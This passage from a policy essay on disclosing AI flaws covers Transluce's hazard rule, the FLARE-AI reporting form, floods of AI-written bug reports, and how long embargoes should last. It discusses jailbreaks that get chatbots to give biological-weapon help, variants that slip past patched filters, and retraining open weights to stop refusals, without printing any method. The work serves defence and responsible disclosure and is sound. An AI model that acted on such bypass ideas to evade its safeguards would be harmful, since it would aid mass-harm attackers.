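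The jailbreak would keep working on old copies of an open-weight model, so Transluce would have to withhold the method indefinitely. The policy's biggest gap for biological findings is that it has no provision for warning companies that sell synthetic DNA or any government agencies. The Canadian guidance does include governments among the trusted recipients.

### Whether the finder should decide alone

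In these examples, Transluce alone classifies the flaw, chooses whether to give notice and judges which details are hazardous, with no commitment to consult an outside expert. A team that understands language models may not notice that an ordinary-looking paragraph solves a difficult problem for someone making a weapon. It may also withhold something that any virology student could find in a textbook. If five teams discover the same jailbreak and four keep it secret, the fifth can still publish it.

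An evaluator may also have selfish reasons to call a finding hazardous. If it needs the developer's permission to run its next test, it has a motive to keep an embarrassing result quiet, and it could cite public safety as the reason. In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, funding or model access were at most partly independent.

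In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) raised similar doubts about the forum's members, counting twelve and objecting that many are closely tied to the AI industry and to a small group of charitable funders.

The best reply is that a written policy lets other people criticise the finder's choices. Bak-Coleman (2026) did this to AEF-1 a few days later in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, going through the standard's rules on conflicts of interest clause by clause. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman pointed out that this misses people who have recently left the company or are about to join it. For comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months.

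Bak-Coleman also pointed to two actual cases. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic for METR had been discussing a job with the company, and METR could still answer "No" to the checklist question. A coauthor of Transluce's own report on chatbots and mental health, which covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI. These cases show where the standard needs changing, though they don't show that either evaluation was biased. Bak-Coleman could make the criticism because the forum had published the standard's wording and, in the first case, because METR had disclosed the job talks.

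The reply is weaker for decisions about hazardous details. Critics can read Transluce's rule about harmful information, and Transluce promises to announce any material change to it. But they can't check how Transluce applied the rule to a finding they have never heard of. Critics will see the mistake if Transluce publishes too much, but by then people will have copied the material. Transluce could still correct a decision to withhold too much, but outsiders may not know about the mistake.

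METR's redaction rule suggests a partial remedy. Whenever Transluce withholds something as hazardous, it could say so in its report, describe the material in general terms, and explain whether its conclusions depend on it. Critics could then ask why so much was withheld or request an expert review of a particular case. In the rare cases where even revealing that a finding exists would be dangerous, Transluce could keep a private record and show it to an outside reviewer.

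## Whether one report form can serve both ordinary and hazardous findings

An evaluator such as Transluce can weigh each finding and decide what to leave out of its report. Most people who come across a flaw have no policy for deciding this, so what they write down and who receives it depend largely on the form they fill in. FLARE-AI has one form for every kind of flaw. It suits most flaws well, but someone reporting a jailbreak for biological weapons would go through much the same steps as someone reporting a leaked password.

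### Twelve systems and five problems

Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies, public databases of AI failures and the OECD. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025.

Of the 12 systems, only Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's allowed anonymous reports. Nine offered a way to make a report public, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organizations. The longest form was not the most comprehensive.

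| System | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| AIAAIC, a public incident database | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE's AI incident form | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| The OECD's proposed framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

From the survey and the interviews, Longpre and colleagues drew five problems for a new form to solve:

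- Many finders don't know which channels exist, or whether they can stay anonymous and publish later.
- Channels accept different things and sort them into incompatible categories. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, for example, but its bounty covers only three.
- Forms collect different information and often miss what the recipient needs. To fix a flaw, a developer needs the model, the version, the product through which the finder reached it, and the country. Most forms collect only the model's name.
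- Recipients seldom pass reports on, and they have no common format that would let software do it for them.
- Few systems give any guidance on material that is illegal even to possess.

The experts wanted conflicting things. Finders asked for a short form and recipients for a thorough one.

### How the form works

A finder begins by answering three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic.

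The first two answers on the FLARE-AI form sort reports into four types. If harm has already happened, the report describes a security incident when an attacker could be involved and a "real-world incident" otherwise. If no harm has happened yet, it describes a vulnerability when an attacker could use the flaw and a "hazard" otherwise. "Hazard" has its safety-engineering meaning here, so a hazard report is the type least likely to contain information that could help with a weapon. Any added question about dangerous details should therefore use a different word.

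The finder then sees only the fields that fit the case. Six are compulsory: the system, the type of flaw, a description, the effects, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Contact details are optional. A complete report can have up to 30 fields. Severity has two fields, one for the individual and one for society, to catch flaws like sycophancy.

The finished report is a file that software can read, so a developer's system could pick out the model and the severity and send the report to the right team without anyone retyping it. FLARE-AI can also convert the file into the formats that CERT/CC and several vulnerability databases use. It keeps no central copy of the report. In the last step, the finder downloads the report and picks recipients from a list of dozens of organizations, some preselected based on the finder's answers.

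Much of the delivery does not work yet. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, released the system on 1 July as a demo that delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to take them. CERT/CC's VINCE platform is already connected. Longpre and colleagues also worked with MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and report that several partners have committed to connecting. Finders have to send the file to everyone else themselves, which is still easier than filling in a dozen forms, a task that Zhu and colleagues estimate could take a day or more.

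### A lending assistant that treats applicants unequally

Suppose a researcher tests a bank's AI assistant, which suggests loans to customers, with 500 pairs of invented applications, each pair identical except for the applicants' names. In 60 pairs, the assistant steers the applicant whose name suggests one ethnic group towards a more expensive loan, and in 15 pairs it steers the other applicant towards the more expensive loan. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

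The first question is hard to answer because the researcher has shown how the assistant behaves but doesn't know whether any real customer has paid too much. A "yes" produces an incident report and a "no" produces a hazard report, although the evidence is the same. FLARE-AI sends reports of actual harm to incident databases, so the answer may also affect who learns of the flaw. An "unknown" option would help, as it does elsewhere in the form.

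In the rest of the form, the researcher can name both the bank's product and the model underneath it, describe the affected group, attach the 500 pairs with an explanatory note, and fill in an optional field for statistical evidence. Another part of the form covers causes, such as the training data, but the researcher can only guess at those, a problem academics described to Longpre and colleagues. Nothing in the report would help anyone do mass harm, so all of it can go to every recipient, including the public databases.

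A claim of unequal treatment should probably have to include the statistics. At present, a finder can complete FLARE-AI's required fields with a single anecdote, which the bank could easily dismiss.

The bank may not be on the list of recipients, who are mainly AI developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. FLARE-AI also doesn't format reports for regulators. The researcher would have to download the file and send it to the bank and the financial regulator separately.

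### A jailbreak that works on several models

Suppose a researcher finds a prompting technique that gets several companies' chatbots to give accurate help with a biological weapon. The form classifies this as a vulnerability because nobody has been harmed, an attacker could use the technique, and it has nothing to do with child abuse.

The next fields cover the access and resources an attacker would need and the tactics they might use. The form also has space for the steps to reproduce the flaw and for evidence files. A sample report by Longpre and colleagues, about an attack that recovers part of a model's hidden parameters, outlines the method in both the description and the steps to reproduce. That level of detail is right for most security flaws. In this case, however, the researcher could end up with the jailbreak and the dangerous answers in a single downloaded file.

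FLARE-AI's distribution list would then include the developer of every model the researcher had tagged, along with security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The databases would get only the public part, but the developers would get the full report, in some cases by email, and it could stay in an inbox for years.

A careful researcher could avoid most of this. None of the six required fields has to contain the prompt or the answer, so the researcher could name the models, write that they gave detailed help with a biological weapon, attach nothing and offer to supply the rest securely. But the form doesn't suggest this. It highlights optional fields to encourage people to add more detail, which is the wrong advice for this report.

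Even so, the form could let all the affected developers learn about the jailbreak on the same day. A private report would go to only one company, and an NDA like OpenAI's would prevent the researcher from telling the others. Each developer can test its own model once it has the method, so the researcher doesn't need to collect dangerous answers from every chatbot to work out which ones are affected.

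### The branch for child abuse material

If a finder says a report involves child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI blocks the ordinary submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Among the 12 older systems, only the AI Incident Database's form had guidance on such material, although Google sends researchers to a separate process for illegal content.

Child-safety experts gave advice on this branch that would also matter for weapons. They warned that finders would describe the same problem under different headings, so the guidance appears when someone selects sexualization, "harms to children" or human rights. They also recommended two reports. One would send the evidence to a body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, and the other would give FLARE-AI a cleaned version that named the model and the kind of risk. Some wanted to remove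 free-text boxes from the cleaned version in case a finder pasted in something illegal.

The appendices describe no comparable branch for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content. One passage refers to "illegal or highly sensitive content" in general, but only child abuse material has its own question, warnings and destination. The routing rules send security flaws to CERT/CC and actual harms to incident databases, but include no route to a health agency or a weapons specialist. The difference may be due to who was consulted. The 32 organizations included Thorn, which works on child safety, but none that works mainly on biosecurity.

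People are likely to send weapons content anyway. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, gave a bomb-making recipe as an example of what someone might report. A bill in Congress would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The database would store what FLARE-AI avoids storing, so it would need a rule for handling dangerous details before it accepted any reports.

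### A hazard question or a separate channel

One remedy is to add a fourth yes/no question on whether the report's details could help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. If the finder answered yes, the form would remove the fields for reproduction steps and attachments, shorten the description, and clear the preselected recipients. The finder would choose from a short list of the affected developers' designated contacts and perhaps one coordinator. The report would not go to public databases until somebody had checked its wording.

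Removing the details makes a report harder to verify, but FLARE-AI already has a field for a session identifier, which could help. The developer could use it to look up the conversation in its own records and read the jailbreak and the answer, so the finder would not have to copy either into the report. This would not work for a model that the finder had downloaded and run privately. Other developers could not learn the method from the identifier, so they would need a secure way to get it.

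The other remedy is a separate channel, such as a developer's private bounty or the AI Threat Fusion Center that Hersman proposes. Its staff could have biological expertise and suitable computers, and hazardous text sent there would not pass through a general-purpose form. But finders would again have to work out where to report, and to do that they would first have to recognise that a finding is hazardous. A novice who doesn't will use the ordinary form, where nothing would stop them from attaching the hazardous text in full.

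The hazard question is the better starting point because it reaches people who don't know that special channels exist. Reporters could still send the details through a separate channel once their answer had identified the report as hazardous. The branch for child abuse material already works partly this way, since it starts in the common form and leads to a specialized destination.

Unlike abuse material, biological findings still have no recognised body that takes reports and knows what to do with them, which is why Hersman wants to build one. Developers also need to see the jailbreak, so a form can't simply refer the finder to another body. For now, a hazard branch could direct people to the affected developers' private contacts and send CERT/CC a version without the details. That would be an improvement, though it would leave out the agencies and DNA companies that might need a warning.

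### A queue full of AI-written reports

Changes to GitHub's bug bounty show how much pressure reporting systems are under. In July 2026 GitHub (2026) split the programme into public and private tiers. The public tier pays $10,000 for a critical flaw, while the private tier, open to researchers with a record of good findings, pays $30,000 or more. The public rate was previously $20,000 to more than $30,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub also limits researchers without a sufficient record on HackerOne to four initial submissions, to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports.

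Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, has suspended payments and takes AI-assisted reports only if the finder has checked them by hand and can prove it with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which covers open-source projects, stopped taking submissions in March. Leong (2026) described how a flood of machine-written reports at Apple obscured a real flaw in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*. In October, Garland (2026) reported similar trouble at Google in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*.

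Better reports have not relieved the workload at curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 because so many reports described bugs that didn't exist. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that when curl returned to HackerOne in March, the junk had nearly vanished, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By May he was getting more than one a day, and his wife was worried about his working hours (Stenberg, quoted in Willison, 2026).

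Many of these reports describe the code accurately but overstate how serious the problem is. Stenberg examined a batch of 45 AI findings and confirmed about 11% as vulnerabilities, while 36 were ordinary bugs. The change proposed in one finding would have created the weakness it was meant to prevent. He judged the batch high quality but thought far too many of the findings were labeled vulnerabilities.

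Checking reports costs far more than writing them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that assessing one report takes hours to days. He also cited an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000.

According to figures that Ellis (2026) heard at a conference talk and cites in *Needle problem?*, Microsoft now receives around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem isn't real. At the current rate, that takes about 2,400 hours a month, the full-time work of roughly 15 people.

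FLARE-AI could spread this burden to more organizations. Sending one report to ten organizations saves an honest finder a day, but it also saves a day for someone sending an AI-written false alarm, which then takes up an hour at each organization. Because FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports, recipients can't always filter by the sender's record the way GitHub does. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that handling a flood of minor reports would be one of the main difficulties for such a system.

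Ellis, who helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, regards limits on who may report as a stopgap. He argues that a real vulnerability is a risk no matter who finds it, and that recipients should fix how they process reports. The argument is stronger for hazardous findings, because the finder may be a virologist with no record on any bounty platform. The four initial submissions that GitHub allows would be enough for that person.

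GitHub's standard of proof would cause more trouble for hazardous findings. In an earlier post, GitHub asked for a working demonstration of exploitation and told researchers, "Show us the impact, don't just describe it." That is a sensible way to filter out speculation about software flaws, but with a biology jailbreak it would encourage the finder to extract more complete weapon instructions and send them in. Nextcloud's request for screenshots would do the same. A hazard branch needs a form of proof, such as the session identifier, that doesn't require the dangerous text.

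### When the finder answers the hazard question wrongly

A finder without biological training could easily answer "no" wrongly. The details would then go to every recipient on the list, and nobody could reliably get them back. Longpre and colleagues plan to scan free text for personal information, and a similar scan could warn the finder when a description looked like weapon instructions. Several plain questions would catch more cases than one general question, because a finder can say whether the AI's answer concerned a pathogen without judging how useful it would be.

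Wrongly marking a finding as hazardous is easier to correct than missing a hazard. If a finder marks a chatbot's textbook chemistry as hazardous, the developer gets a vague report and has to ask for the details, and other people hear about the flaw later than they should. A finder who isn't sure should therefore mark the finding as hazardous, since the recipient can always release details that turn out to be harmless.

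This rule takes a lot of specialists' time when there are many reports. A service might receive 10,000 reports a month, as Microsoft does, and ten of those might be hazardous. If the question flags all ten and 2% of the others, specialists receive about 210 reports, 95% of them false alarms. At an hour each, that is slightly more than one full-time specialist can review. If AI tools exaggerate danger as they did in Stenberg's batch and the question flags 20% of the others, specialists receive about 2,000 reports and the service needs a dozen specialists. People with that expertise are much scarcer than software engineers.

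Recipients can reduce the exaggeration by making a "yes" less attractive. That answer should restrict who sees the report, but should not by itself bring a larger payment or a faster reply. Someone would still need to look at these reports quickly. A first reader without biological training could set aside those that name no model, give no session and describe nothing specific, but would sometimes discard a real finding that was badly written up. Briefly asking for the missing facts would be safer than rejecting the report immediately.

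Companies might also prefer the restricted branch for embarrassing reports. The finder should choose the branch, and a developer that wants to move a report into the restricted one should have to give a reason. Otherwise, a report of the lending assistant's bias could be restricted in the same way as the biology jailbreak.

### What nobody has measured

Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination. There are no figures on whether it leads developers to fix more flaws. The published evidence consists of expert opinions and sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. The sessions exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers then corrected. They provide little evidence of how well the form would work for a member of the public who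 has just received an alarming answer and isn't sure what it means. Most of the organizations consulted were North American or European.

An increase in reports would be hard to interpret. Curl's reports doubled, but many of the extra ones took a long time to assess and revealed no vulnerability. It would be better to track each report from submission to the developer's decision and then to a repeat test of the model, and to record the staff time spent. Because FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally, recipients would have to agree to share those figures.

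The designers could test a hazard question sooner by giving volunteers invented findings, with harmless placeholder text in place of the dangerous passages, and recording who answered "yes" and what each person pasted into the description. The test would be more useful if the volunteers included both biologists who had never reported a flaw and security researchers who report them every week, because the two groups would probably make different mistakes.

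## Whether an embargo helps when a flaw cannot be fully fixed

An embargo gives a developer time to make a fix while few attackers know about the flaw. Meanwhile, users keep trusting a product they might otherwise use more carefully, other people may find the same flaw, and the developer has less reason to hurry. In conventional software, the secrecy is usually worth it because it ends with a patch. Many AI flaws have only a partial fix and some have none, so it is harder to say what the secrecy achieves or when it should end.

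### A small model of an embargo

The numbers in this example are made up. Attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding a flaw on their own, and the developer needs four weeks to fix it. A week is "exposed" if attackers know about the flaw and can still exploit it.

If the finder publishes at once, there are four exposed weeks. If the finder waits for the fix, there is about an 8% chance that attackers find the flaw first. On average they would find it halfway through, leaving two exposed weeks, and 8% of two weeks is 0.16 weeks, or about a day. More generally, if attackers find the flaw at a steady rate of *r* per week and the fix takes *T* weeks, secrecy leaves an expected *T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r* exposed weeks. Other inputs give very different results:

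| Attackers' weekly chance of finding the flaw | Weeks to fix | Exposed weeks if published at once | Expected exposed weeks if secret until fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 4 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 2% | 52 | 52 | 20 |
| 2% | 4 if public, 10 if secret | 4 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 4 if public, 10 if secret | 4 | 7.3 |

Secrecy helps little when attackers will soon find the flaw anyway, and it can do harm if it also slows the fix, as in the last row. If no fix ever comes, secrecy only delays the exposure. The delay averages about 50 weeks if attackers have a 2% chance of finding the flaw each week, and less than three weeks if they have a 30% chance.

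The table doesn't account for what users can do to protect themselves once they know about a flaw. At 2% and four weeks, publishing immediately is better only if warned users can avoid more than 96% of the harm. At 30%, the threshold falls to about 53%. People can't protect themselves from a stranger who uses a jailbreak to plan a biological attack, so a public warning would prevent far less harm than either threshold requires. If a chatbot gets medical doses wrong, though, users who know can stop taking its advice, and secrecy doesn't reduce their exposure because the flaw does harm without an attacker.

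The model also assumes that a flaw is as bad when one attacker knows about it as when everyone does, which understates the value of secrecy. On the other hand, it assumes that the fix works completely.

### How soon other people find the same flaw

AI has raised the weekly chance that someone else will find the same software bug, dramatically so in some projects. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. It still tells them to share the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, only with maintainers who ask for it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had suggested a similar rule in a message quoted in Peisach's *Documentation* (2026). The kernel's experience resembles the 90% row of the table, where four weeks of secrecy save less than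 half a week of exposure. Although the people reporting these bugs are not attackers, attackers can use the same tools.

Other maintainers have been tempted to follow. Jeremy Stanley wrote to a security mailing list that he felt like giving up embargoes for bugs found with language models. A contributor posting as ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, called publishing such bugs absurd because it would help attackers and put maintainers under more time pressure. This contributor had reported about a dozen bugs to one large project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. The sample is small, but it suggests that the kernel's rate of duplicates may not apply everywhere, since the kernel is among the most closely examined software in the world.

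A hint about a flaw can quickly raise the chance that someone else finds it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes one such case. Anil Madhavapeddy maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, and in August 2026 he received a private report of a bug that someone had found with Claude Fable. He posted a proposed fix publicly so that other people could check it, and about ten minutes later strangers were probing his website for the bug. His own AI agent had needed only a rough idea of the problem to find it. He also cites an older experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities with their catalogue descriptions and 7% without them.

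Schneier (2026) highlighted the case in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoting Simon Willison's remark that discovery this fast looks incompatible with existing open-source embargoes. At that speed, developers certainly cannot fix a bug in public and keep its importance secret. An embargo can still work if the developer prepares the fix in private, which an AI company can do more easily than an open-source project.

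Nobody has published comparable rediscovery rates for jailbreaks. They could be lower for a model available only through the developer's servers, because the developer can see an attacker's prompts and close the account, whereas anyone can scan open-source code privately for as long as they like.

### Whether publicity makes developers work faster

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides the best-known evidence. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly vendors patched public and undisclosed flaws. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood stays constant over time, disclosure would shorten a ten-week wait for a patch to about four weeks.

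The last two rows of the table use these figures. With a 2% weekly chance of discovery, secrecy is still much better than publishing at once, even though the fix takes ten weeks. The two are equal at about 11%. Above that, the slower fix does more harm than the secrecy prevents.

The estimate may be unreliable because finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-examined the researchers' data, from 2001 to 2003, and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer. This is probably because people tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix those first, so the answer depends on how well the analysis adjusts for severity. After making its own adjustment, the post concludes that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% in a later version. But in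 the type of regression it uses, a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and its average coefficient for private reports is positive. The result therefore seems to show that privately reported flaws were patched faster, though the author calls the model's fit very poor.

A later study looked at 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, publishing exploit code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and did not create urgency among companies. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Arora and colleagues studied how fast vendors release patches, while the later study examined the security of corporate networks and considered working exploits rather than disclosure in general. Together they suggest that a finder can pressure a vendor by announcing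 a flaw, but should be slow to publish the means of exploiting it.

Neither study measured the effect of a deadline. A vendor that knows publication is 45 days away already feels some of the pressure of publication on the first day, so a modern embargo probably slows repairs less than the 2010 figures imply.

There seems to be no similar study of AI developers. The nearest figures concern ordinary software bugs that AI models found. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects by 2 November, and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so the share should rise. The projects had a nominal 90-day disclosure deadline. Around June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted ten findings that were past the deadline but that Anthropic had not disclosed, and another 168 that would reach it within a month.

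More pressure probably would not have helped much. Madhavapeddy points out that maintainers can't check and release fixes any faster than before, however many bugs AI finds. A large AI company has paid staff and decides what they work on, so it is more like the vendors that Arora and colleagues studied. Publicity could well make the company prioritize a repair, but it can't make an unsolved research problem easy.

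### Current time limits

Organizations that report software bugs have settled on quite different limits:

| Organization | Usual limit | What starts the clock | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | First report to the vendor | Shorter if attackers are using the flaw, longer if a technical standard must change |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Report to the vendor | Almost none |
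| Anthropic, for reports made from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs, 45 for the rest | Report to the vendor | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; a 14-day extension if a fix is progressing |
| Linux kernel | 7 days | Completion of a fix | Up to 14 days for critical bugs; no delay for public ones |
| OpenAI's five-stage plan | None | — | — |

The kernel's seven-day limit starts only when a fix is ready, so a difficult bug could stay private for months before that. Anthropic's 30-day limit includes the time spent making the fix.

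Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers bugs its models find in other people's software. It generally doesn't cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, so the move from 90 days to 30 doesn't commit Anthropic to a timeline for disclosing a jailbreak in Claude. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the disclosure period ends.

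Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days after a patch comes out before publishing full technical details. Project Zero has dropped this kind of delay, and the probes on Madhavapeddy's website suggest that it was right to. The delay may still hold back less capable attackers, who would otherwise have the published explanation to work from, but it no longer gives most users a safe month to update.

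Short limits can also cause damage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages in a single week of November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The outages suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. Hurried repairs to AI models can cause problems too. When Anthropic quickly trained a classifier on new attacks, the classifier wrongly blocked more harmless questions about advanced biology.

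OpenAI's approach depends on events more than dates. Its outbound policy of June 2025, announced in OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), left timelines open-ended by default, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI’s New Approach to Third-Party Vulnerabilities*. In October 2026 the company proposed a process for critical flaws in widely used software, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out in five stages:

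1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the bug and build a fix, using advanced models to look for ways around it.
2. Some affected organizations get early notice so they can adapt the fix or prepare temporary protections.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

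The participants would reconsider the timing of disclosure if attackers began using the flaw, word of it leaked, a public patch revealed it, or a stalled repair increased the danger to users. OpenAI hasn't settled how long the secrecy should last and has asked maintainers and others for their views.

The plan came out of a two-month effort to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), the secrecy held until just before the patches were ready. Companies around the world had to scramble, and many sites had already gone offline as a precaution. Preparing so many organizations still seems better than surprising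 all of them, but the case shows how hard it is to keep a secret that many people need to know.

These limits don't transfer directly to the behaviour of AI models. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other safety problems from its policy on assigning CVE numbers and sends them to separate channels. A software deadline is based on the assumptions that the vendor can write a patch, that users can install it, and that the finder can safely publish if the vendor doesn't release one. Each assumption can fail for an AI flaw, and a single number of days, including Transluce's 60, can't make up for that. It makes more sense to ask what must happen before it is safe to publish each kind of flaw.

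### A bypass that the developer can block on its servers

An embargo works best for a jailbreak in a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can protect every user at once without anyone installing anything. Anthropic has said it can often adjust its filters within ten days of learning about a new method. In the calculation above, publishing immediately would mean ten days of exposure. If the method is kept secret until the filters are adjusted, the expected exposure is under four hours with a 2% weekly chance of discovery, and about two days with a 30% chance.

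It is hard to know when a flaw is gone. A repair may lower a jailbreak's success rate from nine tries in ten to one in fifty, but an attacker can still succeed by trying more often unless the developer notices the attempts and closes the account. Slightly altered versions of the method may also get through, in which case publishing the original would save attackers most of the work of finding one.

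The embargo on the method should end when a repeat test fails to reproduce the problem, not when the developer announces a fix. The finder or another outsider should run the test, with many attempts and some variations that the developer hasn't seen. If the jailbreak also works on other developers' models, those developers need to pass the same test.

That condition would let one slow company keep everybody else silent, so there should also be a fixed date for a more limited announcement. Thirty days would be reasonable if most filters take about ten. The announcement could name the affected products, describe the kind of harm and say which developers had fixed the problem, without explaining the method. This would put some pressure on a company that had done nothing. Attackers would also learn where to look, which is a real drawback, though "this chatbot has a weakness in biology" is far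 less useful to an AI agent than a catalogue entry that points to the faulty code.

### A model whose weights are already public

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch. Old software packages that no longer get security updates pose a similar problem, and OpenAI is asking for ideas about those too. That problem is milder because most people running an old package want it to be secure, while someone who wants dangerous answers from a model has good reason to keep the unsafe copy.

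No repair can end this embargo, so keeping the flaw secret only delays its exposure. Attackers can also test the model on their own computers, where no filter records their attempts and they have no account to lose, so they will probably find the flaw sooner. If they had a 30% chance of finding it each week, withholding it would delay exposure by less than three weeks on average.

Even a short embargo is useful if people act during it. Many people use open models through hosting services, which can add filters or move to the new version. Companies that have built the model into a product can do the same. The embargo should last until the main hosts and known users have had time to act, and should end early if someone else publishes the method. A few weeks is probably enough. After that, further secrecy won't get the remaining unsafe copies updated, because they mostly belong to people who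 don't know about the update or don't want it.

The finder can then publish a warning not to rely on the old version's safeguards. Whether to publish the jailbreak depends on how much it adds. A skilled person with the weights can often retrain a model to stop refusing, so the jailbreak may give that person nothing new, but it could help someone who doesn't know how. The dangerous answers should stay private in either case.

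Safeguards on other companies' models also give limited protection. Claude Fable refused when Madhavapeddy asked it to look for more bugs in his own library, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several. A finder who reports a dangerous capability in a closed model should therefore expect the developer's restrictions to matter less once an open model can do the same work.

The best time to find such a flaw is before release, when the developer can still delay and fix it in every copy. An outside tester who finds a serious problem at that stage should ask for a later release date, not just a period of secrecy.

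### A dangerous capability that only an outside defence can counter

Sometimes the developer has nothing to repair because the model is doing what it was built to do. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a tool that designs viruses, where the remedy is better screening of DNA orders and other people could build a similar tool within a year.

In this case, attackers can wait for the next tool instead of discovering anyone's secret. If better screening takes a year and a rival tool appears after nine months, the result is three months of exposure even if nothing leaks. Faster work on the screening can eliminate that gap.

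Telling more defenders can speed up the work, but it also makes a leak more likely. It can still be worthwhile. With a 2% weekly chance that attackers learn of the capability and a defence that takes 52 weeks, the expected exposure is 20 weeks. If bringing in dozens of DNA companies doubled the weekly chance to 4% but halved the time to 26 weeks, the expected exposure would fall to about ten weeks. These inputs are again invented, but they show why an embargo limited to the developer could be the worst option for this kind of finding.

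OpenAI's plan is a better guide here than a fixed deadline. Under the plan, whether an organization gets early notice depends on how it protects people, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can handle sensitive information. Those chosen receive only the information they need for their job. For example, a DNA company needs to know which kinds of sequence its screening misses, but not the prompts that produced them.

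General secrecy about the capability should end when the defence is in place or when a comparable tool becomes freely available, whichever comes first. If the tool comes first, the public would be warned before the defence was ready, but attackers could already get the capability, and companies that had not heard about the problem would need to start work. The designs would remain secret.

### Whether permanent withholding still counts as disclosure

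The Linux kernel's security team already keeps reports, discussions and exploits permanently confidential unless the reporter agrees to release them. The kernel's bugs still count as disclosed, because the fixes are public and any competent programmer can see from them what was wrong.

No public fix can substitute for publishing a dangerous answer about a pathogen, so something else has to. A finding whose details are permanently withheld from the public still counts as disclosed if everyone who can reduce the danger gets the details they need, and the public learns which system was affected, how serious the problem was and whether it has been dealt with. If only the developer hears of the finding, the finder has made a private report, which may be right for a short time but leaves users and other developers no better informed.

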